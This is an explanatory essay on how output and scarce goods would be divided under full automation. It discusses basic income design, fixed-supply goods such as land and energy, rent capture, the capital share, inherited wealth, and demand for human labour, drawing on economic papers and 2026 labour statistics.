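# Sharing Scarce Resources When Little Human Labour Is Needed

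## What does a basic income leave undecided?

Most working-age households today live on pay from work. Under full automation, when machines can do every task that production requires, output would no longer depend on human work, and people would need another way to get a share of it. The best-known proposal is a basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no means test or work requirement. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) name Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters of a basic income.

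In *Economics in the Age of AI*, Ikeuchi uses full automation as a thought experiment, without predicting when it will come. Ikeuchi concludes that ordinary goods would no longer run short, and that the main economic problem would become how to divide the things machines cannot multiply, such as land in a convenient part of a city. A basic income would do much more to help people get ordinary goods than to settle who gets these scarce things.

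### What a wage does

A nurse who earns $5,000 a month has, most obviously, an income. The money covers rent and groceries.

The same $5,000 also limits how much the nurse can take from what everyone else has produced. A surgeon on the same ward may take several times more. Fair or not, those proportions result from millions of separate bargains between employers and staff, so nobody has to set them all. A government that replaces wages with a payment has to choose the amount itself.

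Workers can also stop working. If a hospital's nurses strike, it has to close beds, so its managers have a reason to negotiate. Large groups of workers have used the same threat to press for political representation as well as pay. Someone who lives on a basic income has nothing comparable to withdraw.

Wages spread income and leverage widely because most people can work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that everyone has one brain, whereas a person can accumulate unlimited capital and leave it to heirs. How income divides between labour and capital therefore matters a good deal. Economists call the portion that goes to owners of productive assets the capital share. Suppose a bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and power. If the bakers receive $600 and the owner of the shop and ovens keeps $400,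 the capital share is 40 percent. If the owner then replaces the bakers with a machine that runs unattended, the capital share rises to 100 percent, even though the shop sells the same bread at the same price.

### Where wages stand in late 2026

Wages are still the main source of income. In the United States the unemployment rate, which counts people who have no job and are looking for one, was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 163.6 million people had work, or 59.3 percent of the population aged 16 and over. Unemployment was down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, even though the number of people with jobs had fallen by about 120,000, while the number neither working nor looking for work had risen by 2.2 million.

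The most widely quoted count of jobs lost to AI comes from the bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, roughly one for every 790 people now at work. The count covers only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts caused by weak sales, since an executive may prefer to blame AI. As of June, Goldman's modelling put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects.

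The number of planned job cuts for which employers cite AI has varied widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, but Lichtenberg points out that this work ends when the buildings are finished.

The division of income has changed more than employment has. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, at 52.8 percent for nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the share held roughly steady between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. An index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm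 Business Sector* (2026) series shows a further fall of about 0.7 percent in the third quarter.

Employee pay and benefits came to a lower 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The nonfarm business figure differs partly because it includes an estimate for the labour of the self-employed, and partly because it leaves out government and some other sectors.

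Neither series shows that machines have replaced workers, and sharing output without wages remains a problem for a possible future. The long decline began well before current AI systems existed, and pay can rise while labour's share falls if profits grow faster. In the year to the second quarter, though, hourly compensation in nonfarm businesses fell 0.1 percent after inflation. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, Reuters reported, but he urged the country to prepare for serious short-term disruption.

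### What a basic income is, and what trials can measure

A basic income is paid regularly, unlike a one-off grant, and in cash, unlike food stamps. It goes to everyone, including millionaires, although the tax system may take it back from them. Unlike unemployment benefit, it continues when the recipient finds a job and does not require anyone to look for one. Trammell and Ho distinguish it from free public services for all basic needs, and from schemes in which people or the state own the machines and live on the returns. They add that a government might forbid people to borrow against future payments, much as US law does with Social Security, so that nobody could trade a lifetime's income for a lump sum.

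Researchers have tested basic income in trials. They typically pay some hundreds or thousands of people every month for a year or several years, and compare them with similar people who receive nothing to see whether recipients work less, whether their health changes, and whether they find it easier to keep up with bills. A well-run trial can give good answers to those questions. The answer about work is important for a country that depends on its workers, because the taxes that fund the payment come largely from people with jobs. Under full automation, output would hardly change if recipients cut their hours.

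A small trial cannot show how paying everyone a basic income would affect prices. Suppose researchers pay $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in a city of a million. The extra $1 million a month is spread across the city's shops and landlords, and rents do not move. If the government pays all million residents, the total is $1 billion a month, and everyone looking for a flat can bid more for it. Comparing recipients with non-recipients would not reveal a change in rents, because both groups rent in the same market and would be affected equally. A trial that paid an entire town would come closer, since researchers could compare its prices with those of other towns. But traders would bring in extra goods from outside the town, and a whole country cannot count on that to the same degree.

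Basic income trials also cannot test questions of ownership and politics. The money comes from a research grant or a ministry's budget, and the trial does not change who owns the city's firms. No finance minister has to defend the payment through a recession, and no group of taxpayers has much reason to organise against it. Participants also know when the payments will end and that there will be jobs to go back to.

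### What the payment leaves open

Public debate about basic income focuses on what it would cost and whether people would stop working. Some writers have gone further and proposed answers to the questions below. The definition of a basic income leaves these questions open, so two countries could adopt one and end up with very different societies.

A basic income leaves undecided what the payment should keep pace with. In a country with an average income of $80,000 a person, a basic income of $12,000 would be 15 percent of the average. If the government raises the payment only in line with prices, and average income grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, then after thirty years the payment will buy the same amount as before but equal only about 3.5 percent of the average. Where most people work, many recipients would also have rising wages. Growiec and colleagues treat disposable income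 as the sum of after-tax wages, after-tax returns on capital and AI, and a lump-sum transfer. A person with no wage and no assets has only the transfer, so the rule for adjusting it determines their standard of living.

They recommend tying the payment to capital income and funding it from taxes on capital. They expect that, once AI can do every essential task, the income share of physical capital such as computers and robots will rise toward 100 percent, so a payment linked to anything else would fall behind. Their model deliberately leaves people's preferences and the structure of markets unspecified, and it supports the prediction that capital's share will rise better than it supports any particular figure. If the payment were linked to capital income, recipients would also take a cut whenever profits fell. The model allows for foreign owners, whose returns leave the country, and a state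 that imports its AI may find little at home to tax. Whether people should own part of the capital themselves, instead of receiving a payment out of taxes on it, is a separate dispute.

A later parliament can cut a basic income that an earlier one enacted. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that a basic income gives people too little control over production to be stable in the long run. On this view, democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers who lived close together, and such workers could organise. Once robots do the work, elites lose that reason to share. Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour few people consider valuable. These transfers are good evidence that support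 can outlast a person's usefulness to employers, but weaker evidence about full automation, since today's pensioners live in states that still need workers, and most of those workers expect to grow old.

A government would also have to define "every person". Children might receive the full amount, half of it or nothing, and recent immigrants, citizens who live abroad and prisoners might or might not qualify. If the budget is fixed, including more people makes each payment smaller. A fund of $600 billion gives $12,000 each to 50 million adult citizens, but only about $9,200 each if 10 million children and 5 million foreign residents also receive equal shares. Some critics would also exclude people who could contribute something but choose not to, arguing that those who share in the benefits of cooperation owe something in return.

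A basic income is worth only what it can buy, and the supply of some goods does not grow when people have more money to spend. For example, 300 households might want the 100 flats above a beach. The market-clearing price is the rent at which exactly 100 households still want a flat, say $2,000 a month. If every household then receives a basic income of $1,000 a month and enough of them put it toward housing, the rent rises until again only 100 want a flat. In the extreme case it reaches $3,000, and the landlords collect the tenants' entire basic income. Bread is different because bakers respond to higher demand by baking more. The value of a basic income therefore depends on how much of what people want is in fixed supply, like the flats.

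Finally, some goods perhaps should not go to whoever pays most. A person's willingness to pay for something, meaning the most money they would give for it, depends on wealth as well as desire. A student who has followed a band for ten years may be able to offer only $60 for a concert ticket, while a banker with a free evening offers $300. If the ticket is priced at $200, the banker gets it. The same problem arises with more important goods, such as a place in a good school or an appointment with a specialist. A basic income gives the student a little more to spend but does not change the banker's wealth.

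One alternative is rationing, which means assigning a good by a limit, a lottery, a queue or a rule because its price does not clear the market. A supermarket does this in a shortage when it limits each customer to two packs of toilet paper. Another is in-kind provision, where people receive the good itself, such as free school lunches, instead of money to buy it. Trammell and Ho note that proposals for a world after human labour rarely limit transfers to a list of necessities, though free basic services are an exception. Ikeuchi, however, suggests that a future basic income might combine money with energy quotas and rights to basic healthcare and education. A government that did this would have to decide which goods to guarantee and for how long, as well as how much cash to pay.

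## What stays scarce when machines do most of the work?

Ikeuchi imagines a society in which automation extends beyond factories to legislatures, ministries and courts, where AI supports and in some cases carries out the work. Even there, Ikeuchi expects land, natural environments, energy and rare metals to remain limited, along with social status and political influence. These are scarce for different reasons, and the reason determines whether more machines would help.

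### Why some things stay scarce

Nobody can manufacture another Lake Como or add copper to the earth's crust. Economists call these fixed-supply goods. For land, the limit matters most where many people want to be. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They can imagine the very rich bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but not of the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

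Power stations, chip factories and high-voltage lines are scarce because they take years to build. These shortages eventually end unless demand grows as fast as supply.

A therapist can see perhaps thirty clients a week, and no machine can give her more hours. Machines may offer substitutes, and Trammell and Patel count an economy as fully automated if customers regard these as reasonably close. Some customers will still want a person, just as people who own recordings still go to concerts. The supply of human attention might even grow under full automation, since people without jobs would have more time to teach the piano or sit with a sick neighbour.

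Finally, some things are scarce by definition. Better schools can teach every child more, but only one child in ten can finish in the top tenth. People value a positional good for how it ranks against what others have, so not everyone can have it. Political influence is similar, because one person's greater say over a decision leaves less for everyone else. More machines cannot relieve this kind of scarcity, but more kinds of contest might, because someone who ranks low at tennis may rank high at chess.

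One object can be scarce for several reasons. For example, a flat overlooking Central Park occupies a fixed spot, sits in a tower that took years to build, and impresses visitors.

### Keynes's two kinds of need

John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, argued that growth would satisfy the needs that matter most, which he called absolute. People feel these needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, since "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Absolute needs could be met, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that people would rather spend their remaining energy on something other than getting richer.

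Keynes predicted that living standards in the more advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He expected the struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem, to be solved or nearly solved by then, provided there were no major wars and no large rise in population.

Keynes's optimism depends on relative needs coming to matter less to people. He expected morals to change so that people would see the love of money as a kind of illness, but he gave little reason to think they would also stop competing for rank. His two classes of need also overlap. A job applicant may need a better suit because the other applicants have bought better suits, even if she does not want to feel superior to anyone. A family that wants a lakeside house so that it can swim has an absolute need in Keynes's sense, but growth cannot satisfy that need for everyone.

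### Hirsch's positional goods

The British economist Fred Hirsch built a theory around goods like the house by the lake in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He called them positional goods but never defined the term precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs it as a scarce good whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's positional goods therefore include old master paintings and access to the seashore as well as status symbols. The American economist Robert Frank later gave the term its narrower and now more common meaning, a good whose value depends heavily on comparison.

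Hirsch contrasted the positional economy with the material economy, where rising productivity can keep increasing output. He drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1958 had used "oligarchic wealth" to mean satisfactions that only a minority can ever enjoy, such as living in the most desirable part of New York.

Hirsch thought that as people met their basic needs, they would turn to positional goods, with one of three results. The good may become crowded, as when families move to a suburb to be near the countryside and developers then build another suburb beyond it. If property rights or zoning keep newcomers out, the good goes to the highest bidders. Where employers choose among applicants, as with leadership jobs, they demand more and more education for the same post. People put in more effort, but many end up no better placed than before, so growth brings frustration and renewed arguments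 over distribution.

Tyssedal stresses that this can happen even if nobody cares about status, simply because more people want to swim than the shore has room for. Hirsch's account is therefore harder to dismiss than a complaint about vanity.

Critics have mostly objected to how much Hirsch concluded from it. In *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, Gershuny (1978) attacked as fallacious the claim that economic growth is nothing more than inflation in the price of scarce positional goods. The claim is surely false, but in Tyssedal's reading Hirsch accepted that growth had met basic needs for food, clothing and shelter. In *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2016) accepts that some goods are inherently limited but thinks Hirsch took the idea in a needlessly gloomy direction. Lee has a point, because fixed supply matters little where there are good substitutes.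 Not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, to use his example, but a family that cannot may be happy on another coast. Tyssedal also corrects Hirsch's description of the competition as zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain only what another loses. The supply in many of Hirsch's examples is only nearly fixed, because a town can add a few houses without spoiling the neighbourhood, and a government can build a road or return farmland to nature.

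### Ten plots on a lake

Suppose 100 households bid for ten lakeside plots, and no household may buy more than one. Their savings run from $10,000 to $1 million in steps of $10,000, and each household would spend up to half its savings on a plot. The ten richest win. The price settles at about $450,000, because the eleventh-richest household has $900,000 and would pay no more than half of that.

If everyone's savings double, the eleventh household can bid $900,000. But the price of the lake plots doubles too, the same ten households get them, and only the sellers in this market are better off.

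A basic income gives each household the same amount instead of doubling what it has. If every household would spend the same fraction of its savings, the payment only pushes up the price, as with the flats above the beach. But equal payments can change who gets a plot when some households want one more than others. A keen swimmer with $400,000 might spend 80 percent of it on a plot, while a lukewarm neighbour with $1 million would spend 40 percent. The neighbour wins, by $400,000 to $320,000. If both receive another $1 million, the swimmer can bid $1.12 million and the neighbour only $800,000. A payment has to be large compared with existing savings to change the winner.

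Now suppose ten households have $10 million each and the other ninety have $100,000 each. A rich household willing to spend 2 percent of its fortune on a lake plot can bid $200,000, twice what any of the ninety owns, so the ten rich households get all ten plots. The price only has to pass $100,000 for this to happen, so even a fairly low price can leave most people with no chance.

If all 100 households have $1 million, their bids differ only because their tastes do. The plots go to the ten households that want the lake most, at a price just above what the eleventh would pay. This is the best case for selling the plots instead of assigning them by some other rule, but the other 90 households still go without.

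So far the example has ignored who owned the plots before the sale. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which people consume machine-made goods, a good in fixed supply and everything else. Once spending on the machine-made goods is settled, a household's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of its share of all other purchasing power and its share of ownership of the fixed good. If the fixed good is land and the weights are equal, a household with 1 percent of that purchasing power gets the use of 0.5 percent of the land if it owns none, and 2 percent if it owns 3 percent.

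### How much of the money do landlords take?

The supply of housing is less fixed than that of lakefront land, because builders can build more when rents rise. How much more they build largely determines who benefits when governments help tenants.

In the early 1990s France extended housing benefit to low-income tenants who had not previously qualified. Gabrielle Fack (2006), in *Are Housing Benefit an Effective Way to Redistribute Income?*, compared the change in their rents with the change for slightly better-off tenants. She estimated that each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. She thought the main reason was that the supply of housing barely responded to demand.

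Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross found a much smaller effect in the United States. In *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (2015), they tracked the rents of individual homes as the government issued more vouchers, which cover part of a poor tenant's rent up to a ceiling. They found no effect on rents overall, but rents rose for homes priced near the ceiling, most of all in cities where builders add few homes when rents go up.

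Cash has an even smaller effect on prices where sellers can increase supply. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen villages in rural Kenya. The money came to over 15 percent of the local economy's annual output, yet prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence about goods that local firms can supply more of, but weak evidence about rents in a crowded city.

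A universal payment would differ from all three programmes. Vouchers, like small basic income trials, reach too few people to add much to total demand, so they may understate the effect of paying everyone. But tenants can spend a basic income on anything, so some of it would go on food or travel. The French estimate is therefore a warning for cities that build little, but it probably overstates the share of a basic income that landlords would capture.

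### Does cheaper output make land dearer?

Automation might raise rents even without any new payment. If food and furniture become almost free, people may spend what they save competing for land. Song shows that this happens only if total spending on machine-made goods falls, and lower prices do not guarantee that.

Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on machine-made goods and their price drops by 90 percent. If it buys five times as much as before, it spends $500 and has $500 left for other things, including a better location. If it buys ten times as much, it still spends $1,000 and can bid no more for land than before. If it buys twenty times as much, it spends $2,000 and has less left for rent.

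In the model, the total rent on fixed-supply goods is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the economy's total resources, qX is what people spend on machine-made goods, and β/γ is the ratio in which they divide the remainder between fixed-supply goods and everything else. If Keynes was right that people can have enough of the basics, qX will eventually shrink and rents will rise. Song keeps β/γ constant, however, so the model leaves out one change that Hirsch expected, a growing preference for scarce goods as people become richer. Rents could then rise even if qX stayed the same.

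### Electricity for data centres

AI use has grown faster than the energy needed for each task has fallen. That energy has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency. Yet data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 percent more. The number of users has grown, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

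The report projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. In November the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised the 2030 projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours and projected that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions would rise 70 percent by then (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

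Three percent of the world's electricity is modest, but competition is fierce because data centres are built faster than the equipment they depend on. The IEA describes slow grid connections and expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Some American developers have responded to the slow connections by planning their own gas-fired power plants. To be reliable, these plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses. The developers must also compete for gas turbines, and turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

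A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices for nearby households, depending on how much spare capacity there is. If supply is tight, the extra demand can force the utility to invest and raise prices. Prices can fall if power plants are partly idle, because a large, steady customer spreads the plants' fixed costs over more sales.

Owners of scarce hardware may not profit from it for long either. Song simulates an economy with a fixed stock of computing equipment and a fixed demand for its output. As technology gets more out of each machine, owners' scarcity income falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In another simulation, the hardware caps output below what people want, and scarcity income rises from about 446 units to 607. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether computing capacity still limits what people can do than to count chips.

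### The share of income that goes to natural resources

Owners of land, minerals and energy receive a small share of the world's income, which is surprising if these resources are the ultimate limits. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts the share at less than 5 percent, and at about 3 percent in 2019. It has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled. The estimate covers fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not urban land. Trammell and Patel note that including urban land would make the figure much higher, so the 5 percent is a poor guide to the cost of living somewhere popular.

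Natural resources' share of income could stay low for a long time because producers have found ways to use fewer resources per unit of output. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. When it equals 1, the price of an input that becomes relatively scarcer rises just enough to keep its share of income constant. When it is below 1, the price rises more and the share grows. Since 1970, workers and machines have increased faster than natural resources while the resource share has stayed flat, so Eden and Kuruc infer an elasticity of about 1. If natural resources fell by half relative to workers and machines, the elasticity would have to be as low as about 0.21 for their share to reach 30 percent of income.

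Full automation could reduce natural resources relative to other inputs by much more than half. If more machines made the combined input of workers and machines a thousand times larger while natural resources stayed the same, the same formula would give resources a 30 percent share at an elasticity of about 0.72. That elasticity is hard to rule out from historical data, because a halving of relative resources would then raise the share only from 3 percent to about 3.9 percent, a change that swings in fuel prices could hide. Eden and Kuruc do not extend their estimate far beyond past experience.

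Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, and then presumably to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until then, the low share limits how much a tax on natural resources could raise.

How long the low share lasts depends heavily on growth. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) consider what happens if AI raises the growth of electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15 percent. Use would then grow a thousandfold in about 49 years instead of 234. Nachtrieb and Smith, who works for the space company Blue Origin, conclude that AI could bring the earth's energy limits forward from millennia to decades. That overstates their own result, in which the time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so growth five times as fast would cut it to about a fifth, from centuries to decades. The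 calculation also assumes that growth stays constant until the energy runs out, but rising energy prices would probably slow it well before then.

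## Who receives the output if nothing is done?

Only a few percent of the world's income comes from natural resources. Most of the rest goes to workers or to the owners of things people have built, such as factories, offices and computers. If governments left taxes and ownership as they are, the division of output under full automation would depend on how much went to owners and how many people owned anything.

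In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing unless redistribution, a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future, because machines will no longer need workers.

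### Why more machines have meant higher wages

If a building firm has ten carpenters and three hammers, a fourth hammer is worth a lot, but a fortieth is worth almost nothing because every carpenter already has one. A firm with spare hammers gains more from hiring another carpenter, so it offers higher pay. So when rich people save and buy equipment, they raise wages and lower the return on the equipment they already own.

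Trammell and Patel argue that the need for human labour has kept capital accumulation from driving inequality ever higher. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour has been holding production back.

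Economists call two inputs gross complements if piling up one of them lowers its share of total income, and gross substitutes if piling it up raises that share. A standard production function covers both cases:

Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. The number p measures how easily one input can replace the other. Capital and labour are gross complements when p is below 0 and gross substitutes when p is above 0. At p = 1, the highest possible value, they are perfect substitutes, so a fixed number of machines can always take the place of one worker. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then

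capital share = aK^p / (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)

With a = 1/3 and one unit of capital per worker, owners start with 33 percent of income. The table shows what happens when capital per worker rises a hundredfold.

| | Capital share | Wage (start = 1) | Return on each machine (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, K/L = 1 | 33% | 1 | 100 |
| K/L = 100, p = −1 | 0.5% | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| K/L = 100, p = 0.5 | 83% | 4 | 40 |
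| K/L = 100, p = 1 | 98% | 1 | 100 |

With p = −1, a hundredfold increase in machines cuts owners' total income from them by 98 percent, so owners would stop buying long before that point. With p = 0.5, the same increase raises their total income fortyfold.

Wages also rise more with p = 0.5 than with p = −1, because output grows sixteenfold instead of by half. With p = 0.5, wages quadruple even though labour's share of output falls from 67 percent to 17 percent. If machines and labour are perfect substitutes, adding machines does not raise wages.

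Automation can also change the technology itself by giving machines tasks that people used to do, which raises a in the formula. If a rises from 1/3 to 2/3 in the p = 0.5 case, output triples again, but the wage drops from 4 times its starting level to 3.5 times.

### From a high capital share to concentrated wealth

A high capital share would not cause inequality if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Trammell and Patel measure how far the United States is from that with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two randomly chosen households divided by twice the household average. If the average income is $100,000, a Gini of 0.42 means two randomly chosen households' incomes differ by $84,000 on average.

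The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, the American income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American figure to exceed 0.75, because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. An ordinary house in Kansas City does not help anyone build robots or generate power, so its owner would gain little from automation. Shareholders would gain more, and investors in young AI companies would probably gain the most.

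The gap would then widen if some families saved more than others. Two families might each start with $100,000 and earn 20 percent a year on it. If the first saves 90 percent of its return, its fortune grows by 18 percent a year. If the second saves half, its fortune grows by 10 percent. After fifty years the first family has about $393 million, roughly 33 times the second family's $11.7 million. The first family spends less than the second for the first 23 years, but more every year after that.

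Today, heavy saving by the rich tends to lower returns and raise wages, which limits the gap between the rich and everyone else. Under full automation it would do neither, because new machines would not need workers to run them.

Richer families may also earn higher returns. A large fund can spread the cost of good managers and research over more money, and Piketty documented that the biggest American university endowments earned the most between 1980 and 2010. If both families save half their return, but one earns 24 percent instead of 20, that family ends the fifty years with about 2.5 times as much wealth as it would have had at 20 percent.

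Small savers cannot buy some of the best investments. New firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large private investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Like other economists, Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to firms whose value lies in secret technology. Outsiders find this technology hard to price, and a firm would make it less valuable by describing it. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, because a firm has little reason to seek money from the public if the public has almost nothing to invest. But Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might make such firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings. The claim about returns is therefore less certain than the claim about saving.

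Other work suggests that automation could raise the return on wealth in general. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021), automation makes firms want more capital, savers supply it only at a higher return, and people who are already rich build their fortunes faster. In the model, the automation of routine jobs accounts for about 75 percent of the rise in inequality among top American incomes since 1980. But Moll, Rachel and Restrepo set the amount of automation to match the fall in labour's share, so the result shows what automation could explain and doesn't rule out other causes.

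Young people now build wealth by saving from their pay, and founders of new companies overtake old families. If wages were negligible and AI systems founded the companies, neither would happen. A child's wealth would then depend on inheritance, meaning how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who saved most and invested for the long run. As a remedy, they propose a steep, worldwide tax on capital.

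### Can owners end up with all the income?

In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) set out conditions that together push labour's share of income to zero. A person can keep adding to a stock of machines but has only one set of skills. Firms must be able to automate every sector, and robots must be productive enough at making more robots. Savers must be reasonably patient, and people must not shift their spending toward labour-intensive goods as they get richer.

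In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. Investors add machines only while the return covers the value machines lose each year and compensates savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, each new machine must return more than 33 percent a year, however many there already are. If the return drops below that, investors stop adding machines, perhaps when capital's share is 70 or 80 percent.

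In the production function with a = 1/3 and p = 0.5, the return on capital falls as machines multiply but never goes below a^(1/p), or about 11 percent. Investors who need a return of 8 percent would therefore never stop building machines, while those who need 33 percent would barely start. An invention that doubled output from the same machines and workers would raise the minimum return to about 22 percent, which could keep investors building when they would otherwise have stopped.

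Albrecht attributes most of the 30 percent to obsolescence, because next year's chip makes this year's less valuable. Obsolescence slows the growth of total computing capacity less than physical wear would, because an investor who replaces an outdated chip gets more computing power for the same money. Capacity can therefore keep growing even though each chip soon becomes nearly worthless.

Inequality could also break records with a capital share below 100 percent. Suppose owners receive 80 percent of income, the Gini is 0.75 for wealth and 0.4 for wages, and the same households rank highest in both. The income Gini would then be 0.68, above South Africa's record. But Albrecht's objection does weaken the claim that positions would become permanent. If wages still made up 20 or 30 percent of income, some people without an inheritance could save enough to buy capital.

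Automation might also slow itself down if it relied on workers' savings, because machines that reduce workers' pay may leave less money to build more machines (Edhan and Hellman 2026, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*). This effect ends once machine owners' savings can pay for further automation, a point that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. They also find that an investor who saw workers' income shrinking would start to rely less on workers' savings even while those savings were still useful.

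Labour's share of American business income has fallen to a record low in the official series, but Haver Analytics, after adjusting for taxes on production and imports, finds no sign of an AI-driven fall in data up to the first quarter of 2026. The official series includes those taxes in the income that workers and owners divide, so the recent surge in customs duties lowers labour's measured share even if owners gain nothing. The longer decline is also disputed. In a June 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, cited research in which the fall disappears once the accounting rules are held constant.

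### Would people still pay for human work?

A different objection concerns what people want to buy. Trammell takes it up in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with an example that looks heavily tilted toward machines. A consumer gets satisfaction of

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work, such as live music. Human work can never provide more than one eleventh of the total possible satisfaction. Nevertheless, if L stays at 1 while machine-made goods multiply, human work takes over the budget. At K = 1 it receives 9 percent of spending, at K = 5 about 52 percent, and at K = 10 about 99 percent. A household with a warehouse full of cars and clothes gains almost nothing from more of them, while a concert is still worth what it always was.

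Imas thinks this could apply to far more than concerts. For example, AI might handle a doctor's insurance forms and read the scans, but patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support. In an experiment he described, people bid real money for an art print and offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one by AI. When the print was one of 500 copies, bids for the human artist's work fell sharply, while bids for the AI's work did not change. People seem to value a connection with the artist, which an artist can offer to only so many buyers.

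Trammell's main reply is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people got cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals brought out new drinks instead of endless copies of one. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of US output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent of output.

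Human services also take up the customer's time. People at a concert can't spend that evening on entertainment provided by machines, and if that entertainment becomes good enough, some people would skip the concert even if it were free. Money might also go into contests such as lawsuits, advertising and arms races, where each side buys more machines because the other side has.

The Mongolian example is less decisive than it looks, because for the past thousand years workers have both invented the new goods and made them. Nobody has seen what happens when everything except human company becomes abundant. As Trammell said in the discussion with Patel, no product's whole supply chain has yet been automated. Even for American computers and electronics, about half the value goes to labour once suppliers are included. Imas added that economists lack basic data on how much extra people would pay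 to keep a person involved, and how that would change as machine-made goods got cheaper. Without these data, neither side can be very confident about labour's share.

A high labour share would not necessarily help most workers either. The Forethought essay notes that the share might stay high only because of the earnings of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrank relative to the economy.

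### Falling behind and going without

Relative poverty means having much less than other people in the same society, and absolute poverty means having too little to live on. The arguments about shares mostly concern relative poverty.

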